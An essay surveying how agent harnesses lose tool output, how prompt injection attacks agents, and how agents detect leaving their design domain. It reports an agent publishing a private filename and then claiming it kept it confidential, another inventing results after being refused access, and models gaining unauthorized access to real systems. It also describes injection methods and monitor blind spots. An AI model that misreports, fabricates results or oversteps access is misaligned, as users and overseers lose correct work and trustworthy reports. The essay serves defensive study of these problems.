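Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured how much tool output failed to reach the model in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. The harness truncated any tool result longer than 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs it truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. The results listed their fields in a fixed order, so truncation always removed the later ones. Among the truncated results, an earlier list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in 4.7%. The agent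 named the right culprit in 40 to 55 of 60 runs when the evidence was in the earlier list, and in 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the later one.

The researchers then tested the cut on its own. With the cut, the agent found the culprit in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without it, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. This culprit caused 14% of all kernel events, so it also appeared at the top of other tables. With a less conspicuous culprit in a larger system, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. These results fit the idea that truncation adds work when the agent can find the answer another way and reduces accuracy when it can't, but the eleven runs in the larger system are too few to settle it.

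Truncation is much rarer in some harnesses. *TurnCost* (2026) found it in 0.92% of 56,164 observations from a harness with a default limit of 100,000 characters. When the truncation notice included advice, such as how to narrow the search, agents narrowed it in 76.9% of their next actions. After a bare notice they did so in 44.0%, though that figure comes from only 50 cases.

Where a framework cuts a tool result matters as much as the length limit. Of seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues surveyed, one has a function that keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool result and another deletes the middle of any result above 20,000 characters, so both would remove line 2,300.

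Compaction can also remove a warning or error. *Harness-Bench* found that in 38 of 237 runs with one combination of model and harness, compaction notices had replaced tool results before the model saw them. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a summary that omitted the agent's earlier file edits, after which the agent made a new plan instead of continuing. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a remedy in Codex, where the model can keep notes and search its earlier context windows. The search helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing.

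The tool itself may leave out the decisive fact. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. The search tool fetched at most 20 documents, so a search for documents from 1920 returned text beginning "Found 20 document(s)" even though 4,772 matched. Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results in the original wording and with the limits stated. For result counts like this one, stating the limits reduced the share of answers with unsupported claims from 62% to zero.

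Having a second model check an answer doesn't help if it reads the same incomplete text. Jeffries had three models judge false answers about result counts, search coverage and estimated page numbers. The models accepted the answers in all 90 judgments when they read the original text, and in none when they read a clearer version. The clearer version sometimes included instructions on how to treat the limits, so the added facts may not account for the whole effect.

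Such losses are hard to study afterwards if the harness records only what it delivered. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared output limits of 30,000 and 100,000 bytes but could draw no conclusion, because the records kept only 2,000 characters of each result, too few to show whether any output had been long enough to reach either limit.

### Length, position and similar wording

Even when the model receives the whole text, it may fail to use part of it. The best-known evidence is "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023), which found that models of the time used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input.

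Newer models differ in how much a fact's position affects them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's novels and varied the length of the text and the position of the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly all the facts wherever they were placed. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the old pattern most clearly. On questions that required an inference, its accuracy fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle and recovered when they were closer to the end.

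Instructions can also lower detection. At its maximum input length, GPT-5-mini found 89% of the facts with an ordinary prompt, but 72% when told not to make anything up. The instruction apparently made it more likely to answer that the information wasn't there. Developers often give agents similar instructions.

Input length itself affects performance. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts of up to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores fell more for retrieving evidence than for understanding code.

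Retrieval is even harder when items have similar wording. In a test called MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must return the reply to a particular one. An agent may similarly have to tell one warning from seven like it. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 for lengths up to a million, while GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3. Some of the decline may again be due to text that never reached the model, because the researchers cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's window.

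The strongest models have since improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that on MRCR between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. These figures cover separate ranges of length, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages in *ATLAS*, but they are strong evidence that input length alone doesn't defeat current models.

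However, all these tests tell the model what to look for, whereas nobody asks the repairing agent whether a package is missing. Shin's radiology scenarios showed how much difference being asked can make. A perfect retrieval score means that the model can find line 2,300 when asked for it. Retrieval scores set at best an upper limit on how often the model would mention the line unasked.

### Reading failure logs

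Software logs are long and contain many similar lines. For *LogDx-CI*, Oin (2026) collected 35 real failures from GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests programs. The logs ranged from 27 lines to over 200,000, with a median of about 5,000. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini) diagnosed each failure from a single input, either the whole log or a reduced version. In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 could also search the original log. Diagnoses earned points for identifying the right type of failure and the relevant files and for giving valid evidence, and lost points for false claims.

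| Initial input | Tokens used per log | Score from a single input | Score with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0.688 |
| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 0.710 |
| Lines that match failure patterns, with their neighbors | 88,355 | 0.639 | 0.722 |
| Matching lines or, if these are too long, the last 200 lines | 19,753 | 0.666 | 0.735 |
| Summary by GPT-5-mini | 537,638 | 0.664 | 0.749 |
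| Very short extract by the compression tool RTK | 810 | 0.249 | 0.689 |

The models did much worse with the whole log than with only its last 200 lines. Low salience explains only part of this, because some logs were too long for the models, which then gave no diagnosis, a failure that is at least visible. The models never made a confident wrong diagnosis with the whole log, but they did in 13% of cases with the RTK extract.

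The pattern filter failed on one log of about 10,000 lines because routine progress messages repeatedly contained words such as "error" and "failed". The filter returned 359,000 tokens, and the Claude models gave no diagnosis. The last 200 lines were still usable because the number of lines selected was fixed, whatever the log contained.

Search tools nearly eliminated the differences between the inputs but required extra tool calls, averaging 2.6 per log after the RTK extract and 0.37 after the summary. However, this agent knew that something had failed, which gave it a reason to search that an agent lacks when its tests appear to have passed.

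### Why most alerts can be false

An obvious response is to have a program flag every suspicious line. Suppose that one line in 1,000 matters, and that a detector catches 95% of those lines and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. In 100,000 lines of output, the numbers are:

| Type of line | Lines | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Matters | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

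Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, or about 4.5%. In general, if b is the share of lines that matter, r the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then:

P(line matters, given an alert) = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Because important lines are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Catching every important line would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

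An agent that stopped to ask the user about every alert would stop about 105 times in a 5,000-line log, and only about five of those stops would be for lines that matter. The user would probably soon approve everything without reading it. Ignoring an alert would be right more than 95% of the time, so people learn to ignore such alerts, and a model trained on similar logs may learn to do the same.

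Ignoring all the alerts is no better, because the agent would then miss every line that matters. Under the previous section's rule, if 4.5% of alerts are real and a check always reveals the problem, a check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents is more than 22 times the burden it imposes. A brief look by the agent will often meet that condition, but interrupting the user often won't. If the agent examines each alert with a second test that has the same error rates, and whose errors are independent of the first test's, about 90 real alerts and 40 false ones remain. About 69% of those are real, but the number of missed lines rises from five to about ten.

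A monitor that watches whole runs has the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which later failed, and judge whether each run was already beyond recovery. About 82% of its warnings were right, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were beyond recovery. It also raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs. If only one run in 20 were beyond recovery, and the catch rate stayed the same with a false alarm rate of 2.5%, only about 38% of the warnings would be right.

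### Limits on alarms in process plants

Operators at refineries and chemical plants faced this problem decades ago. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Two widely used documents now address such floods of alarms: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

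Both treat the number of alarms as a property of the plant's design that engineers have to control. In normal operation, a long-term average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes, and counts more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. At one every ten minutes, an operator would need about 350 hours to get through the 2,093 alerts from the calculation.

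ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the message belongs in a log. Engineers have to justify each alarm, state what the operator should do and assign a priority. A common target is to give about 5% of alarms the highest priority and about 80% the lowest.

These alarm rates don't transfer to software agents because they reflect how long a person needs to understand an alarm and act on it, whereas a model can take in thousands of lines in one call. The requirement that an alarm have a defined response transfers better. A harness could group 500 copies of the same notice into one line with a count, and interrupt the agent only for conditions that would change its next action. It could also limit how often the agent interrupts the user, but a limit doesn't make a detector more accurate. An engineer can meet the limit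 by raising thresholds or suppressing a frequent alarm, and either change can hide an important occurrence.

### Exit codes, severity fields and filters

A program returns its exit code separately from its text output, so long output can't bury it. But the code reduces the whole run to one number. A program may finish successfully after printing 200 warnings, and, as the Obsidian case showed, it may return the code for success after an error. If an agent pipes test output into a command that displays only the last 20 lines, many shells by default return the exit code of the display command, which succeeds even when the tests fail. A nonzero code can also be mistaken for an error, since the search program grep returns one when it finds no match.

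*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an audit in which error fields in tool results flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never included a cause or a fix.

A program's developer gives each message a severity label, such as information, warning or error, without knowing the agent's task. A notice of skipped tests might be labeled as information even though it is the most important line in the output for an agent making a repair. Filtering output by error type can also remove the evidence that explains the error. A mode of RTK that filters this way scored 0.470 in Oin's single-input test, well below the score for keeping only the last 200 lines. Among other things, it had removed the comparisons between expected and actual results.

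Task-specific filters do better but still lose information. *LogSieve* (2026) reduced the tokens in failure logs by 40%, and GPT-4o then assigned the same failure type as it had with the full log in 16 of 20 cases. This measures agreement with GPT-4o's full-log answers, which may have been wrong. Keeping only the end of a log would hide the notice on line 2,300, and a search for "error" would miss it if it said "skipped".

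A harness can also filter output without discarding any of it. One harness that AI agents wrote in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) saves the full output to disk and returns the beginning, the error lines and the end. The agent still has to open the saved file when the extract isn't enough.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran a chemistry simulator and answered questions about its results. When the harness saved the simulator's report to a file and returned a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. The GPT models mostly answered from a second file they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. They then often cut off digits instead of rounding. GPT-5.1 once turned an acidity of 2.75065 into 2.750, although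 the unopened report gave the correct 2.751.

To isolate the effect of delivery, the researchers continued the same GPT-5.2 runs after the simulation had finished, both with the report in the context and with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. Telling them to answer from the report got them to read it, and they then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value.

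### A separate channel for errors

Models can respond incorrectly to even a short error message when it appears in the ordinary tool result. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of failed tool calls. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, change it after a correctable one, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access. When the error was in the ordinary tool result, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. When the harness restated the error in a note next to the user's request, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary and correctable failures.

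That version of the note replaced the record of the failed call. With the record gone, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after only 2% of the errors it couldn't fix, down from 95%. When the researchers kept the record and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. The agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs with the added note, but in only seven without it. In the other five, it wrote a file of made-up results. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the note raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark. Woo and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may need less help.

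A separate channel carries only the failures that its rules recognize. On ToolMaze, the rules produced the right advice for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. An agent that relies on the channel might assume that a call succeeded because no warning appeared. Wrong advice could do more harm, because an error message doesn't always show whether the action took place. If a payment request times out after the money has left the account, advice to repeat the call could cause a second payment.

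## Hostile instructions in web pages, files and tool results

Unlike an error message, a web page may be written to mislead the agent that reads it. Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt, from indirect injection, where it is in an outside source such as an email or a web page. Only indirect injection therefore belongs to the agent's environment. It is hard to keep out because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. The attacker only has to put the text somewhere the agent will later read it.

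Hostile instructions fit the driving model worse than any other kind of event. A ball rolls into the street the same way whatever software the approaching car runs, so a detection rate measured last year is still informative this year. An attacker who sees one wording fail can try another, so a detection rate for injections holds only for attackers like those in the test.

Detection is also risky because the model that has to classify the text is the same model the attacker wants to influence. A pothole, by contrast, doesn't affect the camera that films it. The proper response to a hostile instruction is often to continue the task unchanged, and an observer then can't tell from the agent's behavior whether it noticed the instruction.

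### Recognizing, judging and responding

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an unpaid invoice, and the file contains an instruction to report a lower total. The agent has to recognize that the instruction does not come from the user, judge that it is hostile, and choose how to respond.

The model receives the user's request and the file's contents as parts of one long text, so it may not recognize which part came from the file, even though the harness fetched that file. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* cites work by Ye and colleagues in which models internally represented injected text as coming from the role it imitated.

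An agent also can't decide whether to obey an instruction from its source alone. Agents are supposed to follow "skills", packages of instructions for particular kinds of work, although the user usually didn't write them. Injection attacks on conventional software exploit a program's failure to keep code and data separate. For skills, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), nobody has defined such a separation. An agent can tell a planted instruction from an intended one only if it knows what the skill is for, and the short description that comes with a skill is too vague for that.

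Some injections are harder to judge than others. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies them along nine dimensions, including how clear the instruction is, whether it applies only under a stated condition, and how closely it relates to the user's task. For example, if the user asks about the total on an invoice, an injected instruction about the total is harder to spot than one to change the subject.

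An agent's most important responses to hostile text are ignoring it, finishing the task, reporting the text and stopping, and it can combine some of these. In one run from *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash found a message asking another AI to publish the user's private filename. It wrote in its private notes that it would not comply, then gave the user the correct answer. It didn't mention the message, so the user never learned that someone had tampered with the source.

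### How often agents follow hostile text

Current models follow far fewer injections than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an automated internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, GPT-6 Astra would follow about two of every 1,000 such attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 38. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these are rates per attempted attack in a test environment, not probabilities of a real breach.

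OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported by The Decoder.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
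| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two companies may have selected different attacks and used different safeguards, so comparing models from the same company is more reliable than comparing models across the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark.

Human attackers had some success against all 13 models in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Seeing the agent's full conversation helped participants, but having to meet criteria for concealing the attack made success harder. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability.

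Averages over many models are higher. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes some much older models, a judge model counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Some of the uncertainty is therefore about what counts as following an instruction.

The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat compares two tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while others withstood every attempt. With added safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded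 57.1% of the time.

The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 did much better as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose their scenarios at random.

### How often the user finds out

A user who reads only the agent's final answer may not learn of an attack, even a successful one. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls a successful attack that goes unnoticed a covert success, and finds that it depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. If the agent does, the user gets the expected answer and has no reason to look further.

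Agents that resist an attack may not mention it either. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* tested whether agents told the user about planted messages addressed to another AI. Without an instruction to report such messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the user about a harmful plain-text message in 29 of 32 sessions. Qwen3.5 did so in six, Gemini 3 Flash in one and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. With the reporting policy mentioned earlier, all four reported nearly every such message. But that policy described exactly what to look for, so a general request to report anything suspicious might work less well.

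An agent can also follow a harmful message and then misreport what it did. In six of the experiment's 512 main sessions with harmful messages, an agent did what the message asked. In one of the six, Qwen3.5 published the user's private filename and then assured the user that it had kept the name confidential.

Injection tests less often measure false alarms on harmless material. In the same experiment, 128 sessions used the reporting policy with a source that contained no message. Fixed rules marked 11 of them (about 9%) as reporting a message. Two AI reviewers could both assess ten of those 11 and did not both confirm a report in any of them, so the true rate may be lower. Because hostile pages are rare, even a small false alarm rate would make most warnings false, as with log lines.

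The provider's filter, which runs outside the model, did worse. When the messages were in a simple code, it cut off Claude in 45 of 64 sessions with harmful messages and in 42 of 64 with harmless ones. The encoding probably triggered the filter, since these rates are similar and it never stopped a session in plain text.

An agent that stops without explanation can still get a good safety score. The security company Reco found nearly identical scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what it had found. Both responses prevent the harm, but an empty one leaves the user without a result and unable to tell an attack from a malfunction.

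### Training for recognition or limiting actions

Developers disagree about whether an agent's safety should rest on recognizing hostile text. The probability of harm on a given task is roughly a product:

P(harm) = P(agent reads hostile text) × P(follows it, given that it reads it) × P(harness allows the harmful action, given that the agent attempts it)

Training lowers the second factor, and limits on actions lower the third. Suppose a harness blocks 95% of harmful actions. About two of 1,000 attacks like those in OpenAI's internal test would then do harm with GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly as many as with GPT-6 Astra without limits on its actions.

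The best argument for training is that it has worked without taking abilities away from the agent. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while also rewarding them for completing legitimate tasks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, failures on OpenAI's internal test, which also uses GPT-Red, fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell only by a factor of about three. The two measures differ, but the outside test is the better guide to attackers that OpenAI didn't train against.

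OpenAI reports another encouraging result from a test using a simulated message board, which contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. Astra nearly always found the board, so its result can't be explained by it missing the hostile text.

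The weakness of training is that attackers can keep trying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even a defense that rarely fails gives little protection if each attempt takes almost no effort and one success exposes a company's customer records.

Limits on actions avoid this problem if ordinary code enforces them. For example, a harness could prevent an agent that has read a stranger's web page from sending private data anywhere, however persuasive the page is. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a system of this kind called CaMeL. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, another reads the untrusted material without access to tools, and a program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark,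 compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

This approach also changes what counts as a failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who allows her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that isn't a meeting request contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. By the paper's definition, nothing has leaked, because a genuine request would have obtained the same calendar. If the injection also obtains a private reset code, that is a leak, because no genuine meeting request would have obtained it. A detection test would count both cases as failures. The finding that nothing leaked applies only to the calendar injection, and another injection could still extract the code.

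Limits on an agent's actions reduce its usefulness most when its work arrives in untrusted text. In Chen and colleagues' simulated office, for example, an agent that couldn't act after reading an email could do little of the work. Such limits also don't stop an agent from including a false total in an invoice summary, because the user asked it to report a total. In two of the six harmful outcomes in the hidden-message experiment, Gemini 3 Flash similarly gave the user a planted false count.

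Asking the user to approve important actions is a compromise. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data exfiltration stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions as well as planted text. An injection might override the policy, since it was only an instruction to the model. A harness that blocks the action until the user approves it does not depend on the model's judgment.

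The case for enforced limits is stronger for actions that could cause a large or permanent loss, because even at the lowest published attack success rate, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. To protect the content of its summaries and answers, an agent has little alternative to recognizing hostile instructions, perhaps while comparing that content with a second source.

### Altered road signs

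The closest equivalent to prompt injection in driving is a road sign altered to mislead. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier was a research model, whereas a complete driving system might also have had a map showing the stop sign.

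The driving standards divide such problems by cause. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design falls short, such as a camera that can't read a snow-covered sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 addresses. An altered sign is hard to classify because the attacker never touches the car's computers, but there is a good reason to treat it as a security matter. Engineers can test for snow-covered signs and estimate how often they occur, but they can't estimate in the same way how often an attacker will find a weakness, because the attacker looks for whatever the tests missed.

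Treating the sign as a security matter doesn't remove the car's need for object and event detection and response. A Level 4 taxi still has to notice cross traffic at the junction, whatever the sign appears to say. The sign can also do only limited harm, because at worst it conveys a different traffic rule, whereas text on a web page can contain instructions for anything the agent has the tools to do.

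Hostile text is also easier to produce than a convincing false sign, and it can reach many agents at once. The French transport directorate holds that a system should handle whatever can reasonably be expected within its operational design domain. By that standard, an agent that browses the open web should be able to handle ordinary injections. As part of its monitoring, it would have to track where text came from and tell the user about apparent tampering. But the developer shouldn't assume that the agent will recognize every attack, just as a carmaker shouldn't assume that a camera will recognize every altered sign.

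The developer also cannot leave the rest to the user. A Level 2 carmaker can leave the pothole to the driver because the driver can see it, but a user who reads only the agent's answer never sees the page that contained the instruction.

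## Recognizing that an agent has left the conditions it was built for

An agent can respond correctly to every event and still be working in conditions nobody designed it for. Suppose the coding agent is repairing a program in a test environment, and a wrong setting connects it to the company's live database. No command fails and the agent reads no hostile text, but a mistake that would have wasted a minute in the test environment could now affect every customer.

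An automated car has to notice by itself when it has left the conditions it was built for. According to SAE International, all Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor the limits of their operational design domain and prevent anyone from using them outside it. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether the conditions suit the feature. J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels, imposes no requirements on manufacturers, so this monitoring is part of the definition of Levels 3 and 4, not a safety rule.

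### Passing deviations and domain exits

A domain exit is the point at which the conditions an agent was built for no longer hold, but not every departure from them counts. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 highway feature requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature compensates by combining its sensors, using a digital map or following the car ahead, and keeps driving. Later the lines fade for longer, and the feature issues a request to intervene.

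The standard sets no limit in seconds or meters, so the system must determine when a change in conditions requires fallback. The lane lines fall short of the stated condition on both stretches, but the stretches differ in whether the feature can still drive reliably without them.

Suppose the coding agent's domain includes a working test server. If the server is down for a minute, the agent can read more of the code and run the tests afterwards, but if it is down all afternoon, the agent can't check its repair and should hand the task back. The connection to the live database is more urgent because a single command could cause serious harm. An agent should therefore treat a deviation as temporary only if it has another way to do the work and can't cause such harm in the meantime.

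### What a domain specification would contain

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose an equivalent of the operational design domain for agents at banks and insurers. It covers the use case, data, scope of operation, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. They list 52 candidate use cases, from handling complaints to margin calls, and expect the list to grow.

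They describe permitted actions, autonomy and controls separately because an agent can do many more kinds of things than a car. In their example, a coding agent works on a bank's internal services. It may read code, run tests and propose changes, but it may not merge or deploy those changes, or access secrets such as passwords.

The table adapts that example to the agent that repairs a program. It includes permissions because an agent that gains a new permission has left the conditions its developers planned for.

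| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Can ordinary code check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Code search, test runner | A deployment tool that someone added yesterday | Yes, against a list |
| Data | Source code of internal services | Passwords | Partly, since a password can turn up in any file |
| Permissions | Proposing a change | Merging or deploying it | Yes |
| Task type | Repairing a program | Redesigning who has access to what | Rarely |
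| Users | The company's developers | A stranger who writes in a public bug report | Yes, if every request carries a verified identity |
| Cost of failure | A delay for colleagues | An outage for customers | Only if someone has labeled the systems |

Hsu and colleagues require an agent to recognize when a request, observation, resource or state lies outside its domain, and then to halt, refuse or escalate as its specification prescribes. For example, a market research agent should refuse to take actions related to margin calls. Refusing works well here because the agent hasn't started yet. If the coding agent discovers the live database halfway through a repair, it has to halt and probably escalate.

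An agent can also leave its domain without doing anything unusual if the developer updates the model, adds a tool or widens a permission. In the coding example, the bank's claim that the agent is reliable therefore expires after a month or after any material change, whichever comes first. Some institutions would struggle to apply the scheme at all because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, a firm with many old systems may be unable to list every tool its agent can reach.

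Their paper is a working draft from September 2026, and they have not yet tried the scheme on real deployments. The scheme requires agents to detect the limits of their domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but the paper does not give a value for that threshold. A test would also have to count false alarms on ordinary requests.

### A domain check between planning and action

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that one safeguard can't cover everything because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose three layers. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and the applicable rules. The second uses the current state of the world to determine whether the agent is within its domain. The third controls execution.

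In one example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The plan passes the first layer. The second layer detects that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the domain if the robot stays below a certain speed.

The second layer considers five aspects of the situation:

- the physical surroundings
- what the sensors can perceive
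- context, such as the time of day and who is present
- authorization
- social norms, such as privacy

The layer that checks whether the agent is within its domain produces a yes-or-no result, which is easy to audit. While the agent is within the domain, the layer can also limit its autonomy, its tools and how long it may work before the next check. If the agent is no longer within the domain, the layer restricts the plan, hands control to a person or brings about a minimal risk condition.

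The argument for a later check applies well to software, because nobody can tell from the request "repair this program" that the agent will be connected to a live database. But coding agents constantly revise their plans, so the harness would have to repeat the check, ideally before every action that changes something. The case for exactly three layers is weaker, because the third deals with things like collisions and the force of a robot's arm, which have no obvious counterpart in code repair.

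Bensalem and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that all three layers do their work:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that each layer's guarantee holds. If each is 0.95, the system is safe at least 85% of the time. The bound doesn't require the layers to fail independently. But nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these probabilities for language model agents, whose steps depend on one another and whose plans vary from run to run. The design is still a proposal, and the paper's figures for the robot are illustrations.

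### The circularity problem

Requiring an agent to recognize unfamiliar conditions is circular, because the system that has to recognize them is the same one that may fail in them. For example, an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy will probably also conclude that it is still within its domain.

Cars have this problem to a lesser degree because simple measurements can show whether many of their conditions are met. A satellite receiver can detect that a car is about to leave the approved area even if the software that recognizes pedestrians is performing badly. Of the conditions in the table above, tools and permissions are similarly simple to check, but task types and the consequences of failure often require judgment, which usually means using a language model.

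A second model helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose an agent misses 30% of domain exits and a monitor misses 20%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 60 out of 1,000 exits. But if the monitor missed 60% of the exits that the agent misses, because similar evidence misleads them both, 180 out of 1,000 would go unnoticed, even with the monitor's overall miss rate still at 20%.

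Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on one language model may all fail at once. Using different models helps only partly, since leading models share much of their training data and would all check the same plan.

An agent can also meet unfamiliar conditions inside its operational design domain and familiar-looking ones outside it. *Out-of-distribution detection* flags inputs that differ from a model's training data, but, as Bensalem and colleagues note, it doesn't establish whether the current situation is within the domain. An odd programming style might trigger such a detector even though the agent is allowed to work on that code, while a live database outside the domain can look exactly like its test copy.

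### Models that discounted evidence of real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) documents the circularity problem in detail. Four Claude models working on security exercises were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. The domain specification in their instructions was therefore wrong about the network, and it also didn't define which systems belonged to the exercise.

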